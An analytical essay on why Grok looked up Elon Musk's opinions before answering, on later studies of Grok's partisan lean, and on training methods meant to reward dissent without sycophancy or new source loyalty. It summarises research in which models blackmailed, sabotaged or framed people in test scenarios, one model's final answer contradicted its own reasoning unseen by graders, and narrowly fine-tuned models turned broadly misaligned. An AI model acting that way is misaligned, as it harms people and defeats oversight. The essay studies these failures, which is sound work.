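By 13 July, two days after Willison's post, xAI had added a note to the prompt. According to The Decoder, the note instructed Grok not to automatically form preferences on subjective questions from its developers' public statements, particularly Musk's. In the note, xAI said this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised "a fix to the underlying model".

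On 15 July, xAI gave a fuller explanation, which Willison reproduces. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was Grok 4 by xAI. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The company also described a related fault. When someone asked "What is your surname?", Grok, which has none, searched the internet and found a viral meme about MechaHitler.

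xAI changed the prompt again. One new line begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and rules out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This covers the run that ended in "Palestine" as well as the one that ended in "Israel".

xAI's statement gave no figures for how often Grok had searched for Musk before the change, or how often it did so afterwards. The new line could also hide part of the problem. A model can obey it by skipping the search and still give Musk's opinion, if it has already learned that opinion from its training text. While Grok was searching openly, users could at least see whom it was consulting.

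### Looking for an opinion of its own

Willison had reached much the same explanation a few days before xAI did. On this account, Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so when a user asked for its own opinion, it searched for Musk's as the closest substitute.

The three runs fit this explanation well. Both times Grok was asked what "you" support, it searched for a view that could count as its own, looking to its owner in one run and to its past statements in the other. When asked what "one" should support, which is a request for advice, it searched widely. The persona selection model would predict something similar, since an assistant that Musk owns and promotes is a character who might plausibly share his politics.

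There are two reasons for caution. A trace is text that the model writes before answering, and it may leave out the real cause of the search. xAI also had an interest in an explanation in which nobody at the company had chosen this behaviour.

The explanation is also incomplete, because a model can know who owns the company that built it without sharing the owner's politics. A model from OpenAI could reason the same way about Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Giving such a model the same question and search tool would show whether models tend to make Grok's inference on their own or whether something else led Grok to make it.

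If xAI's account is right, Grok's behaviour resembles loyalty to an employer more than trust in an authority. Grok would have looked up Musk's opinions because he owned xAI, whether or not he was reliable on the Middle East, and might have stopped doing so if he had sold the company.

### Was it in the training?

The promise to fix "the underlying model" suggests that xAI thought the prompt wasn't the only cause, and that training had given the model itself a tendency to search for Musk's opinions.

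Grok could have acquired this inclination in several ways. The most direct is that xAI rewarded agreement with Musk on purpose. xAI may also have rewarded it by accident, if the people rating Grok's answers shared many of Musk's opinions and so gave high scores to answers based on his posts. Or Grok could have learned to associate itself with Musk without any reward from xAI, because pre-training text contains many articles about the two together.

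If xAI had trained Grok to adopt Musk's politics, Grok should have looked up his views however Willison worded the question, and also in the run where it searched for its own past statements. It didn't do so consistently, but this is only weak evidence against deliberate training, because a trained tendency can also be weak or depend on wording.

Outsiders couldn't check why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions because xAI released it without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and testing. *The Decoder* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish system cards. Willison told the Associated Press that Grok 4 was a very strong model but added, "if I'm going to build software on top of it, I need transparency" (Willison, 2025, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*).

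We can't conclude from this case that contrarian training led Grok to rely on one source. xAI's training data and rewards aren't public, so nobody outside the company knows whether it rewarded Grok for rejecting mainstream positions. Even if it did, there is no version of Grok 4 without that training to compare it with.

### Distrust of the media

The instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased is the evidence most relevant to the source-loyalty hypothesis. A model that discounts newspapers on a contested question has fewer sources left, and Musk's posts aren't media reports in the usual sense. The instruction could therefore have made Grok more inclined to use them.

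But Grok had the same instruction when Willison asked whom one should support, and in that run it searched widely and cited the BBC, *Time* and Britannica, so the instruction alone wasn't enough to send it to Musk. The instruction also came with a request for sources representing all parties, which a search of one man's account doesn't satisfy. In the run that ended in "Palestine", the trace refers to the guidelines' suggestion of diverse sources just before Grok searches for its own posts.

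Distrust of the media was therefore at most a contributing cause. It could explain why Grok gave less weight to newspapers, but not why it turned to Musk's opinions instead of, say, statements from the foreign ministries of the countries involved.

### An easy account to search

Grok could look up Musk's opinions because it had a search tool. X's search lets a user restrict results to a single account, which makes one person's opinions unusually easy to collect.

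Search can make chatbots depend on one source even when nobody has trained them to trust it. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the 2026 American elections. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first used established voter guides run by nonprofits, but by the newspaper's second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief.

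Copilot's 75% shows heavy reliance on a single site, but loyalty probably has little to do with it. The site had ready answers to voters' questions, and the chatbots found it. Grok's searches for Musk are different because Grok put his name in the query itself. A search engine can rank a site first, but it can't make a model search for one man's opinion. The search tool also can't explain why Grok searched for Musk in one run and for itself in another.

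Inferred identity is the best supported of these explanations because it accounts for both the choice of Musk and the effect of the wording, but the others could also have contributed. The model's inferred identity could have led it to Musk, training could have strengthened that tendency, distrust could have made it less likely to consult other sources, and the tool could have made his opinions easy to find. Someone with access to the July 2025 model could test these explanations separately fairly easily by changing one factor at a time and counting the searches for Musk.

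| Change | Explanation it tests | Result if that explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that Musk has sold xAI | Inferred identity | It searches for the new owner's views |
| Remove the system prompt and the name Grok | Trained preference for Musk | It still searches for Musk |
| Delete only the line about biased media | Distrust instruction | It searches for Musk less often |
| Remove searches by account | Search tool | It turns to sources that are easier to find |

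The second test has a weakness, because a model may recognise itself as Grok from its training even when nobody tells it so.

### Does Grok still follow Musk?

Since July 2025, critics have claimed that Grok looks up Musk's opinions, that it favours the Republican Party, and that it relies on a particular set of sources. Musk has backed Republicans heavily, so evidence for one claim can look like evidence for all three. But a chatbot could recommend Republicans after reading a hundred websites and none of Musk's posts.

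In November 2025, Grok gave flattering answers about Musk, ranking him above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning prompts designed to provoke such answers. The episode suggests a bias in Musk's favour, but it doesn't show that Grok takes his opinions on trust, since a model could overrate his fitness without adopting his views on immigration.

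Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, provides a better test. xAI presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography read as if a more conservative author than Wikipedia's had written it. The same was true for only about half of the Democrats.

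This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Posztos found that the politicians' own ideology explained the difference between the parties. For the 1,022 politicians who had voting records in Congress, the apparent conservatism of the author rose in a straight line with the conservatism of the politician, and about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. If x is a politician's conservatism, with 0 halfway between the parties, and m is the slope on Wikipedia, the gap between the two biographies is therefore roughly

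Grokipedia − Wikipedia = k + mx,

where k is the gap for a politician in the middle. The gap grows for very conservative politicians and turns negative for very liberal ones, whose biographies read as further left than on Wikipedia. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party.

The stretch seems to be centred near a typical Democrat rather than on the middle, though. If about half of Democrats have a positive gap, the line must cross zero near that point, which makes k positive. A centrist's biography would then read as somewhat more conservative on Grokipedia. Wikipedia isn't neutral either, so the comparison can't show which encyclopedia is fairer.

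Posztos also tested whether the model favoured Musk's allies. If it did, Republicans' biographies should have been more slanted in races where Musk's political organisation, America PAC, spent money. They showed no extra bias. This is evidence that the model doesn't serve Musk's interests in everything it writes. It's weaker evidence about whether the model follows his opinions, because spending money on a race isn't the same as publishing a view that a model could look up and copy.

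### Republicans in 92% of choices

The clearest evidence of a party lean comes from a study by the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University. On 21 October 2026, shortly before the November elections, they asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. They named each race but not the candidates or their parties, and told the models to give one name without hedging. Both models could search the web, and each answered every question three times.

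The headline figures are that Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report that works from the study's public data, shows that these percentages leave out the answers in which a model declined or chose someone from outside the two main parties. With those answers included, the results look like this:

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
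|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 (66%) | 29 (2%) |
| Democrat | 86 (6%) | 1,082 (75%) |
| Another candidate | 24 (2%) | 13 (1%) |
| Declined to choose | 375 (26%) | 313 (22%) |

Either way, both models leaned heavily to one side. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), a French report on the study, adds that the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. This follows almost automatically from how far each model leaned. If one model picks Republicans 92% of the time and the other picks Democrats 97% of the time, they will agree on roughly one race in ten by chance.

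Most people won't have seen these answers, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. The researchers instead used the API, which programmers use to send questions to a model. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what ChatGPT's users experience. Parikh replied, in effect, that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals, and that doing so produced similar recommendations.

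Grok's recommendations weren't wholly partisan. According to Begeek, it usually compared both candidates and was more likely to switch to the Democrat when the Republican had a major controversy. GPT sometimes researched the Democrat but not the Republican.

None of this shows that Grok was following Musk. Musk supported Republican candidates with more than $445 million, so a model that copied him and a model that favoured Republicans would make nearly the same choices. They would differ only where Musk and the party disagreed, such as in a race where he opposed the Republican candidate. The study's data are public, so an easy next step would be to sort the 479 races by Musk's own position.

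### Left-leaning arguments in June

Four months earlier, *The Washington Post* had tested Grok on political issues and found that it leaned the other way. The newspaper's account of the test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), reports that even models marketed as having conservative views, including Grok, used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

The newspaper modelled its test on research from Dartmouth College and Stanford University, which had produced more than two dozen questions that people might ask a chatbot. The journalists used the API without personalisation and limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's summary of the test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments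 in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

The June and October results agree for GPT but conflict for Grok. However, the two tests measured different things, since one involved arguments about issues and the other involved votes. Someone can make the usual case for a higher minimum wage and still recommend the Republican in a particular race, perhaps because of the candidates' records on crime. xAI had also probably changed the model between June and October. The 30-word limit may have mattered too, since it leaves little room for a second argument.

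The June result counts against the idea that Grok had adopted Musk's politics in general, because a model that gave Musk's opinion on every issue would not have favoured left-leaning arguments. It is also a reason not to describe Grok's politics with a single label. "Leans Republican" fairly describes how Grok 4.7 chose candidates when it could search and had to name one, but not how Grok argued in June.

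### Where do the recommendations come from?

Convovo turned off web search in a first trial with 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose a Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three.

Not knowing who was running is unlikely to explain why Grok declined, even though a model's training ends months before an election. In the full version of the trial, the researchers ran all 479 races without search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. According to 林, Grok declined all three times in 441 of those races, and GPT did so in 43.

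According to Begeek, Parikh thinks GPT's choice is largely determined by its weights, while Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and which sources it finds. GPT gave nearly the same answers with and without search, which supports the first claim well. The second claim goes further than the evidence, because a model that declines to choose may still have a preference. Grok's three Democratic choices hint that its preference might be slightly left of centre, as in the June test, but a model choosing between the two parties at random would pick the same party all three times in a quarter of cases.

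A model's weights also partly determine what it searches for. Grok tended to look up the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. The question didn't mention any of these topics. A model that searches for a candidate's record on crime will find different pages from one that searches for abortion, so a political lean in the weights could show up entirely in what the model searches for.

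Hidden instructions are another possible explanation. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the Convovo researchers hadn't written and couldn't read or remove. This text might be a harmless description of the search tool, or it might contain guidance on politics. In July 2025, Willison could rule out an instruction about Musk by reading the prompt, but the Convovo researchers couldn't do the same.

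Giving each model the pages the other had found would help to separate these causes. If GPT then recommended Republicans and Grok recommended Democrats, the sources would explain most of the difference. If each model still recommended the same party as before, the weights or the hidden text would explain most of it.

Grok and GPT used different sources. Grok drew on a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, on X in 41%, and on the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, OpenSecrets and VoteSmart. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

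This describes a group of sources rather than one authority. Even if every answer that used the Christian voter guide recommended a Republican, at least a quarter of all Grok's answers recommended a Republican without it. The figure for X covers every account on the site, so it doesn't show how often Grok read Musk's posts.

Grok doesn't always search this way. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November and recorded more than 15,750 answers. The question was open-ended, so each model had to decide what a voter needed to know. Grok searched more broadly than the others, looking up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. The news outlet it used most was *The New York Times*, which is evidence against a general distrust of mainstream media.

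Convovo ran its main test during the same 18 days, so a change in the news is unlikely to explain the contrast. The difference may come from the questions. Grok turned to a mainstream newspaper when asked to inform a voter, but often turned to conservative voter guides when it had to name a candidate. That would resemble July 2025, when "who do you support" led Grok to Elon Musk's posts and "who should one support" led to a broad search. The two studies also covered different races and counted sources differently, so measuring the effect of the wording would require putting both questions to the same version of Grok on the same day.

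## How can training reward dissent without creating a new authority?

xAI responded to Grok's searches for Musk by changing its prompt. A developer who controls the training can also change what earns a reward. The remedies below address different failures: reversing whatever experts say, following a source that the graders like, and letting dissent on one subject grow into distrust of everything official. Researchers have tested some of these remedies against sycophancy or emergent misalignment, while others are only proposals. None of the tests measured source loyalty.

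### Paying for correct dissent

The simplest change is to reward correct answers instead of unusual ones. Suppose a developer still wants to encourage dissent, and pays 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus B if the correct answer contradicts the consensus. On a yes-or-no question, let q be the probability that the consensus is right, given the available evidence. Repeating the consensus earns q on average and rejecting it earns (1 − q)(1 + B), so rejecting it pays better whenever

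q < (1 + B) / (2 + B).

With no bonus for correct dissent, the model does better by rejecting a consensus whenever the probability that it is right is below 1/2, which is the correct threshold. A bonus of 1 raises the threshold to 2/3, so the model does better by rejecting a consensus that is 60% likely to be right. Adding a penalty for mistaken dissent, equal to the bonus, brings the threshold back to 1/2.

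The choice of questions matters as much as the reward. This table shows how four rules perform on yes-or-no questions when the consensus and the Vale Letter are each right or wrong.

| Rule | Both right | Only the consensus right | Only the Vale Letter right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the consensus | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Negate the consensus | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
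| Follow the Vale Letter | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Weigh the evidence | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The last row is correct only if the evidence is clear and the model can read it. If every training question comes from the third column, negation, loyalty and good judgement all earn full marks. Adding questions on which the experts and the newsletter are both right penalises only negation, and adding questions on which both are wrong penalises only loyalty. Questions on which only the experts are right penalise both strategies, but a model trained only on disagreements would get no practice at judging claims that the experts and the newsletter both accept.

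Let a, b, c and d be the shares of questions in the four columns, from left to right. The best score available to a model that looks only at the two opinions, and never at the evidence, is

max(a, d) + max(b, c).

With equal shares, this is 50%, no better than guessing. An unselected set of questions is much less useful. Suppose the consensus is right 90% of the time and the Vale Letter 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then both are right on 63% of questions, only the consensus on 27%, only the Letter on 7%, and neither on 3%. A model can score 90% by repeating the consensus, while one that weighed the evidence and was right 80% of the time would score lower. A developer therefore has to add cases in which the experts were wrong. Some could come from medical reviews whose conclusions later changed, with the old conclusion as the consensus and the newer trials in the prompt.

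Equal shares also have a drawback, because they make experts look no more reliable than chance. In the experiment with random tags, a model whose sources were each right half the time learned to ignore the tags. Ignoring the source is useful while a model is learning to read evidence, but real medical bodies deserve some weight. One possible solution is to use invented institutions for the balanced questions and state each one's record in the prompt, so that the model can learn to give more weight to institutions with good records.

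### Practice with conflicting sources

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (April 2026) reports the closest test of this design. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on common-sense and school maths questions, each in 13 versions. One version had no outside claim, four had a claim from either a user or a document, and eight had claims from both. The two claims could both be right, both be wrong, or conflict, which gives the same four cases as the table above.

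For comparison, the researchers also trained copies on the plain questions alone. They measured how often each model kept a correct answer when a source made a wrong claim, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when a source made a correct one.

| Model | Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain questions | 31% | 88% |
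| Qwen3 8B | Varied claims | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain questions | 38% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Varied claims | 59% | 65% |

A model that believed every claim would score 0% and 100%, and one that ignored every claim would score 100% and 0%, so both would total 100. The amount by which a model's total exceeds 100 therefore roughly measures how well it tells good claims from bad ones. Training on varied claims raised this excess from 10 to 32 for Qwen and from 11 to 24 for Llama. Training on plain questions raised it to 19 for Qwen and 17 for Llama, so part of the gain came from knowing the material better.

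The training improved the models' judgement but also made them more stubborn, a milder form of the over-correction seen in anti-sycophancy training. The researchers describe the trained models as still very willing to accept corrections, which seems generous given that their acceptance rate fell from 92% to 65%. The sources were identified only as "a user" or "a document", so the experiment can't show whether such training prevents attachment to a named source.

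### Hidden names and hostile graders

If graders reward the Vale Letter's opinions because they like the Letter, a developer could remove the sources' names before grading. The graders would still see the argument and any relevant record, such as "this source was right about 18 of its last 20 teas". This proposal has some obvious gaps. For example, graders who regularly read the Letter would recognise its advice to drink the tea before sunrise even without the name.

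Hiding names might also matter less when the claims are well written. In the study of conflicting sources, models favoured documents over users when the claims were bare assertions, but responded almost equally to both when the claims were tailored to each question. If AI graders react the same way, persuasive prose could win their approval without any name attached.

Graders with different loyalties would help, but averaging their scores still favours the larger group. Suppose 80% of the graders read the Vale Letter. They give the Letter's answer 1.0 and an answer based on the trials 0.8, while the other graders give the same answers 0.2 and 0.7. The Letter's answer wins on average, by 0.84 to 0.78. If the developer instead takes the lower of the two groups' scores for each answer, the answer based on the trials wins by 0.7 to 0.2.

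This rule's weakness is that either group can veto an answer. When one group is mistaken, the highest-scoring answer may be a vague one that neither group objects to. Training would therefore also need to include questions with known answers.

### The surprisingly common answer

On many questions, nobody has a reliable answer key. The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, scores answers without one. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

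Suppose 30 of 100 people say that orrel tea shortens colds, and everyone had predicted that 15 would. The first part of the score, the information score, is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

- for yes, log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69;
- for no, log(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19.

The second part penalises inaccurate predictions, and here it costs everyone 0.07. The minority ends up with 0.62 each and the majority with −0.27, although no authority has endorsed the minority's view. (If people's predictions differ, the formula uses their geometric mean.)

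This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Someone who believes in the tea has a reason to think the belief is a bit more common than non-believers suppose. To that person, the honest answer therefore seems the most likely to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that, in a large enough population with shared background assumptions, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

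The serum doesn't measure where an opinion came from, though. If those 30 people had all copied their answer from the Vale Letter, and the other 70 had never heard of it, the scores would be the same.

### A truth serum for language models

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the serum as a reward in reinforcement learning. In each training prompt, a user made a statement that pushed towards the wrong answer, such as "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital" before a question about the capital of Myanmar. The model answered true or false and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". It replied to each question 64 times, and these replies served as the serum's respondents. The researchers scored each reply against the others, without using the correct answers.

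The main experiment used 800 questions to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user made a statement fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of the four other models, Phi-3 also improved on this test, but the other three changed their answers slightly more often than before. Another test used five-turn conversations in which a user kept pushing back, and measured how many turns passed before the model first gave way.

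| Model | Change in answers that flipped | Change in turns held, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 points | +0.79 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 points | +1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 points | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 points | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 points | +0.62 |

The results differ partly because some models had less room to improve; Qwen3 flipped only 10% of its answers to begin with. The Phi-3 figure also needs some caution. The automatic selection rule picked a version of Phi-3 that never flipped because it gave the same answer to everything. The researchers replaced it with an earlier version, which they chose by looking at the correct answers.

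Training made some conversations worse. In one, the researchers told SmolLM3 to defend a ban on gutka, a chewed mixture containing areca nut, on health grounds. Before training, the model held this position for all five turns. Afterwards, it gave way as soon as the user asked it to reconsider. Its written reasoning still concluded that the health risks justified a ban, but its final answer opposed one. Graders who read only the reasoning would have missed the reversal, so anyone who rewards good reasons should also check that the answer follows from them.

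It isn't clear why the method worked. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer, cut flipping by 13.6 points. Rewarding only the surprisingly common answers made the model collapse onto a single answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the method worked by giving rarer answers larger rewards, because a related scoring rule that does this also worked and two that don't failed. They offer this only as a conjecture, partly because the two failed rules also give much noisier scores, which alone could explain the failures. Where labels are available, ordinary fine-tuning is the better choice because it cut flipping to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

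Two limits of the serum matter more for contrarian training. It rewards a model for reporting what it already believes, so if the model absorbed the Vale Letter's errors in pre-training, the reward will preserve them. It also can't distinguish honesty from systematic reversal on yes-or-no questions, where a group that always gives the opposite of what it believes, and predicts others' answers accordingly, scores as well as an honest one. The researchers think this is harmless for an ordinary model, which starts out mostly honest and would receive lower rewards on the way to full reversal. A model that had already learned to negate the consensus might start close enough to full reversal that the rewards would push it the rest of the way.

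### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a narrow habit from spreading. The developer picks a side effect to prevent and, in every training prompt, tells the model to show it. The model trains on the usual answers, and the developer removes the instruction afterward. As in the experiment with insecure code for a computer security class, the aim is to give the model an explanation for the answers that applies only to those prompts.

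For contrarian training, the instruction might be "You believe whatever the Vale Letter says." The model could then learn the Vale Letter's correct point about one tea without becoming a follower of the Letter. This use is a proposal, but the method has worked well against emergent misalignment, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the best current defences.

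But the developer has to predict the side effect and describe it narrowly. An instruction to "reject all official advice" would also explain the dissent the developer wanted, so the model might learn nothing from that dissent. A user might also bring the unwanted habit back by writing something similar to the removed instruction. The protection can also fail. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, stating an educational purpose for insecure code did not reduce misalignment.

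### Giving the model reasons

Training examples can also include the reasoning behind a dissenting answer. The best evidence that this helps comes from research on conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, and still did so 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations.

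The researchers then had a model write a second set of examples, telling it to think carefully about ethics, and deleted this instruction before training. These examples showed the same good behaviour but explained it more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. A smaller set of 3 million tokens, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked at least as well, and the model trained on it also scored better on a broader audit. Although these examples covered advice, the improvement carried over to Claude's own actions.

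By analogy, a training answer about orrel tea should explain which trials were too small, why the newer ones outweigh them, and what result would show that the official advice was right. The explanation needs to be true, because when researchers trained models on coherent accounts of false news events, most of the models came to treat the accounts as true.

Different explanations can also lead a model to generalize differently from identical answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and clothes, and the second took more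 pro-American positions on politics.

This suggests an experiment on contrarian training. One copy of a model would first train on text in which it rejects official advice when better trials contradict it, and another on text in which it rejects official advice because officials lie. Both would then train on the same dissenting answers about tea. If the cheese result also holds here, only the second copy's answers should show suspicion of officials in general.

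Explanations may also work better than bare rules. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on five safety rules, and it misused them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. xAI's instruction that Grok rely on "independent analysis" is a bare rule, though it was in a prompt and not in training.

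Anthropic's researchers disagree somewhat about how well such training generalises, or at least stress different things. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen signs of this too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations resembling the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own. Teaching reasons seems to improve generalisation without guaranteeing it, so a developer should test a contrarian model on subjects and sources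 that the training didn't include.

### Does a good start protect a model?

A developer might hope to build in good judgement before any contrarian training begins. Tice and colleagues tried something similar for alignment. They pre-trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, changing only what the text said about AI. For one model, they added invented documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the ordinary model chose the bad one 45% of the time, while the model trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Most of the difference remained after the usual later training.

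The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model developed emergent misalignment, and none of the four ways of pre-training consistently protected against it. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship".

The models were small, and the researchers pre-trained each one only once. Still, the result suggests that reading about fair-minded AIs wouldn't stop narrow training from turning a model into a general contrarian. What happens during the contrarian training probably matters more.

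### Leaving the stance to the user

A model doesn't have to take a side on every question. Whether a government should tax orrel tea depends partly on how people weigh health against freedom, and no trial can settle that. If the model sets out the main arguments and leaves the choice to the user, graders have no stance to reward, including the Vale Letter's. This also keeps a popular chatbot from pushing millions of people in the same direction. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps did something like this in October 2026, when they declined to tell researchers whom to vote for.

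Treating a factual question as evenly balanced, with a probability of 50% for each answer, does more harm when the evidence is one-sided. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses −log p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the evidence supports an answer at 55%, a 50% forecast adds only 0.005 to the average loss. If the evidence supports it at 95%, the same forecast adds 0.49, about a hundred times as much. A balanced summary of both sides would badly serve someone deciding whether to stop taking insulin.

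Many questions mix facts and values, and a model can treat the two differently. For example, it can state plainly what a tea does to blood pressure and still leave the user to decide whether to support a tax.

The developer also has to decide what counts as contested. If public disagreement is enough, the Vale Letter can change the model's answer on whether the tea cures colds from "no" to "opinions differ" just by disagreeing loudly. Judging by the evidence instead would prevent this, but it requires the same skill at weighing evidence that the training was supposed to teach.
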